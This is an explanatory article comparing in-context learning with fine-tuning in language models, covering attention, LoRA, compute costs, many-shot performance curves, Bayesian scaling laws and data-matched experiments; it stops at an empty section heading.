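# In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning Compared: How Strongly Each Changes a Language Model, and How Each Generalizes

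## What are in-context learning and fine-tuning, and when is a comparison fair?

In-context learning and fine-tuning are two ways of adapting a language model to a task after its original training. In-context learning (ICL) means putting examples, instructions or documents into the prompt, which changes the model's output but not the model itself. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen data, which changes the numbers stored inside it. Both methods can use the same material, such as three hundred customer questions with their correct answers, and both will usually improve the answer to the next question. Researchers have compared the two since 2020 and still disagree about which changes a model more and which carries over better to new cases. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from comparisons in which more than the method differs.

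### The parts of a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). It does this using a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which it learned during pretraining on a very large body of text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model computes intermediate results, called activations, anew for each prompt, while its weights stay the same.

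Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which tokens affect one another through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are lists of vectors (queries, keys and values) that each layer computes from the activations, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For the last token of a prompt, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax), and takes the weighted sum of the values. A token whose key fits the query gets a large weight. An example early in a prompt can affect the answer only through attention. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

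### Sixteen word pairs, by both routes

Suppose the task is to translate English nouns into French, and there are sixteen example pairs to learn from, such as *sea → mer* and *bread → pain*. The test word is *cheese*, which is not in the examples.

For in-context learning, type the sixteen pairs one to a line, add "cheese →" at the end, and let the model continue. The answer comes from

$$p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{16},y_{16},x)$$

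where $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained weights, $x$ for an English word and $y$ for a French one. No weight moves. If *fromage* now gets more probability than it got without the sixteen lines, the difference is the effect of the context.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named this practice and gave it its first large demonstration, building on earlier work with GPT-2. They tested GPT-3 with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window (few-shot), which meant 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from pretraining. Recognition seems more likely for the word pairs, because the pretraining text surely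 included French and the pairs mostly show which kind of answer should follow the arrow.

Fine-tuning starts from the same $\theta_0$ and needs a measure of how badly the model predicts the sixteen French words. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\sum_{t}\log p_{\theta}(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th French word. If *mer* is a single token and the model gives it probability 0.2, that pair adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at certainty nothing. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss:

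$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The training program repeats the step many times, and one full pass over the sixteen pairs is an epoch. After training, the pairs are no longer needed. The user types only "cheese →", and the model answers from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$, where $\theta'$ are the new weights.

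Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so every task leaves behind a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper version. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, can be as low as one or two. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 hold 98,304 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the product $BA$ can be added into $W_0$, so it causes no delay when the model runs. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the benchmarks of the time. But LoRA restricts how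 the weights can change and approaches full fine-tuning only at high rank, so a result from one method may not hold for the other.

A prompt can contain an instruction, such as "Translate into French", or a document, such as a dictionary page, instead of pairs. Both affect the answer through attention, as pairs do. Fine-tuning can also use documents, as plain text to predict token by token. The effect of any context ends when the text is removed. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) reports that the gains "disappear when the context tokens are gone". A fine-tuned model keeps the change without pairs in the prompt, and carries it into every other prompt, including those that have nothing to do with French.

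### Strength and generalization

Asking which method works better combines two questions, one about strength and one about generalization. Strength is how far a method shifts the model's output distribution, both per example and at the point where more examples no longer help or no longer fit in the context window. Generalization is how the model then behaves on cases unlike the examples.

For strength, Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a unit that applies to both routes. Take a held-out question, compare the probability of the right answer before and after learning, and count the difference in bits:

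$$\Gamma = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{answer})}$$

If *fromage* had probability 1/8 at the start, 1/2 with the pairs in the prompt and 1/4 after fine-tuning, the context raised its log probability by two bits and fine-tuning raised it by one. This measure tracks only the probability of the right answer, and it is negative when the examples lower that probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions measures change in any direction. Chlon and Huang use it when they delete part of a context to see what that part contributed.

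They also prove that the average gain splits into three terms for either route:

$$\text{gain} = \text{bits stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Bits stored is the information about the answer that the context or the new weights hold. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction that this information allows. Prior repair is the gain a model can get from learning the format, even if it learns nothing about which word goes with which. From the sixteen pairs, a model can learn that a single French noun follows the arrow, and it could learn nearly as much about this if the French column were shuffled. So a method can look strong on this measure because it conveys the format well.

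The paper is a preprint from a small lab, and it compares the two routes in a pretrained language model using GPT-2, a model from 2019. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on passages of Shakespeare beat putting the same passages in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, which Chlon and Huang attribute to prior repair. The split itself follows from a few lines of algebra, so it does not depend on the experiments.

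In-context learning can only use as many examples as fit in the model's context window. Fine-tuning has no such limit, but it stores what the model learns from the examples in a fixed number of weights, which already hold what the model learned in pretraining.

Measuring generalization requires other test cases. For the sixteen word pairs, another English noun from the same source is in-distribution. A verb, a whole sentence or a French noun to translate back into English is out-of-distribution. Two methods might do equally well on *cheese* but differ on *fromage → ?*. Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned models may generalize poorly outside the training data and exploit accidental regularities in a narrow dataset. They based this on earlier work with other models and did not fine-tune GPT-3 to check.

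### What makes a test fair

A fair comparison uses the same model and the same examples for both methods, gives each method its best settings, and scores both with a metric that means the same thing for each. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) set out much the same conditions and also require a precisely defined task.

Researchers have often broken the same-model condition, though it seems obvious. In this invented example, a small model and a large one each learn the sixteen pairs both in context and by fine-tuning, and the figures are accuracies on new nouns.

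| | No examples | Pairs in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Large model | 65% | 78% | 84% |

Fine-tuning scores higher than prompting on both models, by 20 points on the small one and by 6 on the large one. But someone who fine-tunes the small model, because training it takes little compute, and prompts the large one, because only large models respond well to prompts, will report 60% against 78% and conclude that prompting is better by 18 points. Moving to the larger model adds 24 points, from 60 to 84 with fine-tuning, and prompting that model instead of fine-tuning it subtracts 6, which leaves the 18-point difference.

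Some published comparisons have used models of very different sizes. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, object to studies that compare a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models of 350 million parameters. A mismatch can also favor fine-tuning. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model of 11 billion parameters, on a few dozen examples per task. T0 is one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, but it scored 72.4% across nine datasets, against 66.6% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. However, T0 had already been trained on a large mixture of other tasks, and it was level with GPT-3 before fine-tuning, scoring 66.9% on the same datasets with no examples. T0's own rise from 66.9% to 72.4% is better evidence about method, together with the paper's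 remark that T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than without them.

It is easier to give both methods the same data than to tune them with equal care, though adding a written instruction to the sixteen pairs in the prompt makes the data unequal. Equal tuning is hard because the two methods have no settings in common. Fine-tuning depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, and a single pass over sixteen pairs may barely change the model. In-context learning depends on the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples. Both methods are also affected by which examples are drawn, so one run of each gives only weak evidence.

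Papers disagree about whether to compare in-context learning and fine-tuning by their loss on held-out answers. Ghosh and colleagues reject this measure for two reasons. The two routes compute the loss with different weights and different prompts, and in their tests the loss fell on slightly corrupted strings as well as on correct ones, so a low loss did not prove that the model had learned the pattern. Chlon and Huang compare the routes by loss anyway. Each side seems right about a different question. The loss is enough to show which route predicts the next answer better, because both routes start from the same model and are tested on the same held-out words. But it depends on the format as well as the rule, so a test that compares right answers with near misses is more informative about which route learned the rule.

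### Where the costs fall

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, while in-context learning adds a little to every query, and adds more as the prompt grows. Liu and colleagues use a standard estimate for models like GPT-3, which is about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token the model processes and six for each token it trains on. A prompt with $k$ examples then takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as the bare query, so each translation of *cheese* with the sixteen pairs in the prompt takes about seventeen times as much compute as one without them.

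The same estimate gives the number of queries after which fine-tuning and in-context learning have used equal compute. Suppose the model has $N$ weights, the examples total $T$ tokens, and fine-tuning makes $E$ passes over them. Training takes $6NTE$ operations, and keeping the examples in the prompt adds $2NT$ operations per query. The totals are equal after $3E$ queries, regardless of the model's size or the number of examples. With 40 passes, that is 120 queries, which is few for a commercial service but many for someone cleaning a single spreadsheet.

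A server can avoid most of this repeated work by storing the keys and values of the examples and reusing them, since in models like GPT-3 they do not depend on the query that comes after. Storing them takes a lot of memory, though. Liu and colleagues calculate more than 144 gigabytes for GPT-3 with 32 examples of 512 tokens each. The estimate of computation also leaves out attention itself, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. This makes little difference for a few thousand tokens. By the formula in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), and with the usual proportions between a transformer's layers, the squared term overtakes the rest when the prompt's length reaches about six times the model's width, or about 74,000 tokens for a model as wide as GPT-3.

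Contexts of that length are now ordinary. In the tests of *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), giving GPT-5-mini a whole conversation, on average about 100,000 tokens, cost 2.9 cents per request. Extracting the facts from the conversation cost 4.4 cents once, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. Ignoring differences in accuracy, extraction was cheaper in total by the second question. That system retrieves stored facts and involves no fine-tuning, but as with fine-tuning, most of the cost comes before the first question.

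It is hard to give the two methods equal computation because the totals depend on how many queries will follow. Ghosh and colleagues match the data but not the computation.

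## How does a model's behavior change as more examples enter its context?

Each example in a prompt adds to the computation needed for every query, so it matters how much the hundredth or thousandth example improves the answers. GPT-3's context window was too small for researchers to measure this. By 2024 some models could accept 128,000 tokens or more, enough for thousands of short examples, and researchers began to plot performance against the number of examples.

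*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with many examples in its prompt, going beyond classification to tasks such as translation and reasoning. Hundreds of examples generally worked much better than a few. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), the prompted model approached or matched specialized systems on some tasks. But the gains depended on the task, and the longest prompt did not always score best. Salim and colleagues object that most of the examples came from the same source as the test cases, because people working with a rare language usually can't get such closely matched examples.

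Agarwal and colleagues also tested flipped labels, a test that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) later adapted in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The model sorts sentences about finance into positive, neutral and negative, but the three labels have swapped meanings throughout the prompt. The test bears on whether examples teach a task or only help the model recognize one, which Brown and colleagues left open. A model that recognizes the task as ordinary sentiment labeling will mislabel every sentence it understands, so it must pick up the new meanings from the prompt to do well.

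### Similar examples or all examples

Adding examples can improve a model's performance because a longer prompt is more likely to contain an example so similar to the test case that the model can copy the example's label. It can also give the model a better grasp of the task from the whole set. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, to distinguish these effects. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and eleven models with downloadable weights, all from 2024 or earlier, on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The longest prompts hold over 5,000 examples from BANKING77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions by intent, or only 220 news articles with their summaries.

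Classification improved steadily with more examples in every model. This makes sense for a dataset like CLINC150, which has 150 classes, too many for a short prompt to show each one. Summarization also improved, but the gains shrank as more examples were added. Translation and multiple-choice science questions improved little, and mathematics improved only when the model was strong and the examples included worked solutions.

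To measure how much a task depends on similar examples, Zou and colleagues removed the tenth of the examples most similar to the test case, then separately the tenth least similar, and compared the scores:

$$\text{SLR}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score at length } l \text{ without the least similar } 10\%}{\text{score at length } l \text{ without the most similar } 10\%}$$

SLR stands for sample learning ratio, and $l$ runs over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80 without the dissimilar examples and 64 without the similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples matter about as much as dissimilar ones. The classification tasks had high ratios, while mathematics, summarization and most of the symbolic puzzles had ratios close to 1. Removing similar examples might also remove the only ones with the right label,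 so Zou and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, and found the same pattern.

On two intent-classification tasks, a model given only the 10% of examples most similar to the input did almost as well as it did with the full set. Bertsch and colleagues had earlier found the same with as little as 5% of the examples.

Zou and colleagues call the high-ratio tasks similar-sample tasks and the others all-sample tasks. The average scores of three of the models show how differently the two groups behave:

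| Model | Task group | 1k tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | similar-sample | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | all-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | all-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | all-sample | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

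The paper's abstract reports good performance up to 64,000 tokens on similar-sample tasks, while its conclusion puts the start of the decline at 32,000. Both fit the scores because the models peak at different context lengths. Six of the twelve do best at 32,000 tokens, five at 64,000, and GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model, at 128,000. On all-sample tasks, the gains are small at any length, and several models' scores have already dropped at 16,000 tokens.

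The all-sample curves may not show a failure to learn. Where a task had too few training examples to fill the prompt, Zou and colleagues repeated them, so the long end of a curve partly measures how well a model handles longer prompts. They also found that on some all-sample tasks, new examples helped little more than repeated ones. Llama-3.1-70B's collapse at 128,000 tokens looks like a general breakdown. The model got stuck in repetitive reasoning and calculated that there are 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though it had given the correct answer, 36, with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that its later training included too few texts of that length.

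### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have extended the curves to longer prompts and to models that reason before they answer. Most of these studies use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, some of which date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models of 2026.

Salim and colleagues tested translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese with prompts of up to a million tokens. They used two models with context windows of that size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Nemotron-8B-UltraLong. On average, examples raised two measures of translation quality, ChrF++ by about 0.04 and COMET by about 0.05 to 0.06. Most of the gain came by 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality fell once the prompt filled half the window or more, and in some settings Qwen translated only as well as it did with no examples, or worse.

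They also varied what the prompt contained. Instructions and answers written entirely in the target language, with no translations, helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of translated sentence pairs. Much of the gain may therefore come from seeing more of the language, similar to the gain from format that Chlon and Huang call prior repair. The comparison is slightly uneven, because at equal length the sentence pairs contain half as much text in the target language.

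When a task has few possible labels, performance can stop improving after a few examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task with two or three possible answers. A few representative examples worked as well as larger sets or better, although this varied with the model and dataset. On QNLI, one of the same datasets, *AdapShot* (2026) reports that a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, peaked later, reaching 78% with 256 examples and then gradually declining. Examples also cannot supply much knowledge that a model lacks. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 23% of TriviaQA questions correctly with 1,024 examples in its prompt.

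Whether performance levels off as examples are added can depend on the metric. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated the difficulty of texts. The correlation between their ranking and the true one rose from 0.603 with no examples to 0.646 with one per difficulty level, then fell to 0.634 as more were added. The share of texts placed at exactly the right level rose throughout. The first example also raised the correlation less for models that reasoned on their own (by 0.016) than for models that answered directly (by 0.080).

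For mathematics the advantage is reversed. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 problems with worked solutions. Models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, were unstable and often got worse, while reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 solutions to 73.07% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning before each answer. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.76% with the same 128 solutions. A plausible explanation is that a readability example mainly shows the model the rating scale, which one example per level can do, whereas a worked solution shows a procedure that the model has to follow and adapt.

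Chung and colleagues also found support for the division in ManyICLBench. Choosing the examples most similar to the question helped on BANKING77 but hurt on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, because problems that look alike may need different methods. They also tested five random orders of the examples. On reasoning tasks, the spread in accuracy across orders grew with the number of worked solutions, while on classification it stayed small. Accuracy measured with a single order is therefore unreliable on reasoning tasks, especially with many examples.

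Training can help a model keep improving as more examples enter its context. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MachineLearningLM* that ordinary models often stop improving on tables of data after a handful of examples. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B further on about three million artificial prediction tasks with up to 1,024 examples each. On real tables from fields such as finance and biology, the resulting model's accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024. With up to 512 examples, it stayed within about 2% of the accuracy of a random forest, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same rows. The prompts left out the column names, so the model had to find the pattern in the numbers rather than rely on what it knew about the subject.

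### A Bayesian law for the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for how a model's behavior changes as examples are added. They treat the model's output as a weighted average over a fixed set of tasks, such as "translate into French" and "give a synonym". Adding examples raises the weight of the task they fit, without changing the tasks.

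Let $\rho_m$ be the weight of task $m$ before any examples (its prior), and let $P_m$ be the probability that task $m$ gives to an example of the kind in the prompt. If all the examples are equally typical, $n$ of them have probability $P_m^{\,n}$ under task $m$, and Bayes' theorem gives the task's new weight (its posterior):

$$p(T_m\mid n)=\frac{P_m^{\,n}\,\rho_m}{\sum_j P_j^{\,n}\,\rho_j}$$

The probability of the next correct answer is the average of the $P_m$ under these weights:

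$$p(\text{next}\mid n)=\sum_m P_m\,p(T_m\mid n)=\frac{\sum_m P_m^{\,n+1}\rho_m}{\sum_m P_m^{\,n}\rho_m}$$

Real examples differ in how much they convey, so Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by a fitted number $K$, the efficiency of in-context learning. They also cut down the number of parameters by treating all the wrong tasks alike:

$$p(\text{next}\mid n)=\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

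Here $\rho^+$ is the prior of the right task and $\rho^-$ that of the wrong ones. $P^+$ is the probability that the right task gives to its own examples, and $P^-$ is the probability that the wrong tasks give to those same examples. Dividing the right task's weight by the wrong tasks' weight gives the odds:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples}=\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

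If "translate into French" starts with odds of 1 to 999, and each of the sixteen French word pairs is twice as likely under this task as under the alternatives, with $P^+=0.8$, $P^-=0.4$ and $K=1$, then the odds after $n$ pairs are $2^n/999$.

| Pairs in the prompt | Weight of the right task | Probability of the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.60 |
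| 13 | 89.1% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 98.5% | 0.79 |

The odds are about even after 10 pairs, and most of the change happens between the seventh and thirteenth pairs. Someone who stopped at five pairs would conclude that the examples do almost nothing. If the prior odds were ten times lower, the curve would move to the right by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 pairs, but it would still level off at 0.8 because $P^+$ sets the maximum in this law.

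Bigelow and colleagues found such S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B, on yes-or-no questions where the examples called for answers the model would not normally give. But each additional example added less evidence than the one before. In their version, the log odds grow with $n^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a fitted number between 0 and 1, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data held out from the fit. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for illustration, the French task would need about 99 pairs instead of 10 to reach even odds, and a tenfold lower prior would add about 77 pairs instead of 3.3.

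Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with a plain power law, $Cn^{-\alpha}+c$, a bounded power law, and a logistic curve. They first used small GPT-2-style models that they had trained on text from five artificial sources. All four formulas fitted the complete curves about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve, and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

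On seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families, the Bayesian law lost its advantage. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian learners. Their law is attractive mainly because its parameters have a meaning.

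The law also cannot describe a falling curve, because its prediction is a weighted average of the $P_m$ and each new example moves weight toward the larger ones. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each model's context window because many models got worse there. The declines in translation and on QNLI need another explanation, such as the models' difficulty with long text.

### What fine-tuning changes in the law

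Because the law separates the prior of a task from the model's knowledge of it, Arora and colleagues could use it to test whether fine-tuning changes the prior, the knowledge, or both. They fine-tuned their small models on only one of the five artificial sources and fitted the law again. A little fine-tuning moved the prior strongly toward that source and left the model's knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Further fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted, but their knowledge began to change after about the same amount of data as in smaller models.

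Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, had a broader effect. It lowered the model's probabilities for examples from every source, including the preferred one, and all four formulas fit the curves worse as training went on.

They also tested a real model, comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned version had lower priors for behaviors that the tuning was meant to discourage, but with enough examples their posteriors still rose to about the same level as in the base version. Other researchers have also reported that unwanted behavior increases predictably with the number of examples. If tuning mostly lowers priors, the arithmetic of the French pairs applies, and each tenfold reduction in a prior only postpones the rise. However, this inference relies on parameters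 fitted to a single pair of models, and other formulas describe the same curves equally well.

### Training with long contexts

Longer context windows let researchers measure a model's behavior over more examples, but training a model on long contexts can make it perform worse without them. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that when a training text already contains the information a model needs to predict the next token, storing that information in its weights helps less with the prediction.

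One study pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books and varied only the length of the training window. Scores on general language tests and multiple-choice knowledge questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. Longer windows take more computation for the same number of tokens, so models trained with windows beyond the peak did worse despite using more computation. It is unknown whether the peak would be at the same length in a model a thousand times larger.

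The fine-tuning experiment used larger models, Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a more direct test. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the models with LoRA on questions from health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents preceded each question, and either none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when they supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

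In small models trained from scratch, this dependence grew with the number of examples on simple operations on bits and strings, but hardly grew on a letter-shifting cipher and did not grow on arithmetic modulo 10. Uzunoglu and colleagues think the dependence appears when working out the rule from the examples is easier than storing it.

They also found that the effect depends on which weights fine-tuning changes. Besides attention, a transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and which earlier research links to stored facts. When the training prompts included relevant documents, models with only their feed-forward networks fine-tuned did better without documents and lost less when the documents were misleading. Models with only attention fine-tuned made better use of helpful documents but were more easily misled by wrong ones.

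## Given the same examples, which does better on more of the same task?

Fine-tuning usually does better on new cases from the same source as the examples once there are plenty of examples and training makes enough passes over them. With few examples, results vary, and in-context learning has sometimes done better. How many examples count as few depends on the task, the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

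### An early win for fine-tuning

In 2022 Liu and colleagues claimed that fine-tuning performed better than in-context learning and took less compute, even with only 20 to 70 examples per task. Their evidence was that T0, fine-tuned with a recipe they called T-Few, outperformed a prompted GPT-3. T-Few also differs from prompting in ways other than the training itself.

T-Few keeps T0's weights fixed and learns a small set of vectors that scale some of its activations up or down, namely the keys and values in attention and the inner activations of the feed-forward networks. Liu and colleagues pretrained these vectors before fine-tuning them on each task. They also added two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes the model for giving probability to wrong answers:

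$$-\log\bigl(1-p(\text{wrong token})\bigr)$$

The penalty on wrong answers adds 0.69 to the loss for a wrong token with probability 0.5, and 0.11 for one with probability 0.1. The other term corrects for length, because a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter T0, adding these two terms raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%. A prompt that contains only questions and right answers has no equivalent penalty on wrong answers.

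The examples also differed, because OpenAI never released the ones in GPT-3's prompts. Liu and colleagues instead drew five random sets of the same size and reported the median. Training ran for 1,000 steps of eight examples each, or between 114 and 400 passes over a set. T-Few also beat the human baseline on RAFT, a benchmark of real-world tasks with few examples, and outscored the best earlier system by 6 points. This was a strong recipe for someone with fifty labeled examples in 2022, but it is weak evidence about whether training or prompting makes better use of the same examples in the same model.

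### Thousands of labeled examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, came much closer to a data-matched comparison, with up to several thousand examples. For five of their six datasets, the task is to choose a label, such as the type of a trivia question or the intent behind a bank customer's message. For the sixth, SAMSum, it is to summarize text-message chats. They tested three versions of Llama-2-7B with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For in-context learning, they filled the prompt with randomly chosen examples, averaged the results over ten draws, and restricted the models' output to valid labels.

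The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, of two of the Llama-2 versions, and the number of examples at which the 80,000-token version first reached 95% of its best accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels | 4k window | 80k window | Examples to reach 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 750 |
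| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token version by an average of 36.8 points across these five datasets. Some of this gain comes from covering more of the labels. If all 151 labels of Clinic-150 were equally common, ten random examples would include about 6% of them, a hundred would include about half, and a thousand would include nearly all. The gain also depends on the model. On Clinic-150, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters leveled off early, and part of their improvement came from outputting fewer labels that were not on the list.

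Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same datasets, both with LoRA and in full. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the accuracy of the best long prompt, even when trained on more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in the context window had the highest accuracy on most datasets, according to the main text, or on "some datasets", according to a figure caption. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning at the same number of examples.

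Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs and kept whichever epoch scored best on the test questions, which, as they point out, favors fine-tuning. In-context learning's lead with few examples is therefore probably real for this model, and full fine-tuning's lead with many examples may be a little smaller than it looks. The study also used only 250 test questions per dataset, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points.

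Bertsch and colleagues made two choices that worked against fine-tuning. They selected its settings using Banking-77 alone, and they gave the fine-tuned model one output per label, starting each output from the model's existing weights for the first token of the label's name. Two labels that begin with the same token therefore started out identical, whereas a prompt contains every label name in full. This may partly explain why fine-tuning did worst on the datasets with many labels. Bertsch and colleagues instead suggest that a classifier with more labels needs more examples to train.

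### Why more examples in the prompt help

Bertsch and colleagues think a long prompt helps mainly by letting the model retrieve examples similar to the test case, and they support this with three experiments. Zou and colleagues think the same about similar-sample tasks.

They first replaced the random examples with ones chosen for each test question by BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. On Banking-77, this raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. A random set of 1,500 has about 19 examples per label, so it will usually include a close match.

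They also found that shuffling a prompt of 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling a prompt of ten, as one would expect if a similar example is useful wherever it appears in the prompt. But sorting 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Apparently an example is useful only if examples with other labels are near it.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that restricted attention. Normally, each example's tokens attend to all earlier examples, so the model could in principle combine them into one rule. Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50 and removed most of the attention connections between blocks, but let the test question attend to all the examples.

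| What each block can attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier examples (normal attention) | 80.0% |
| Itself, the first block and the two blocks before it | 77.5% |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2% |
| Itself and the block before it | 51.2% |
| Itself only | 18.7% |

With the first block and two neighbors available, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. This restriction is fairly mild, since an example in the last block can still attend to as many as 199 others. In another test, they kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. Accuracy rose sharply as long as each block held about ten examples or more, even though no example had many more neighbors than before. So the extra examples seem to help by giving the model more candidates for retrieval.

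If in-context learning works like this on labeling tasks, it resembles a nearest-neighbor search, which can do well with a handful of examples per label. Fine-tuning has to change the weights to learn from the same examples, and may need more of them. That would explain why in-context learning did better with few examples and full fine-tuning did better with many, although Bertsch and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The explanation should not apply to mathematics, where Chung and colleagues found that similar-looking problems can make poor examples.

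### Learning an artificial grammar

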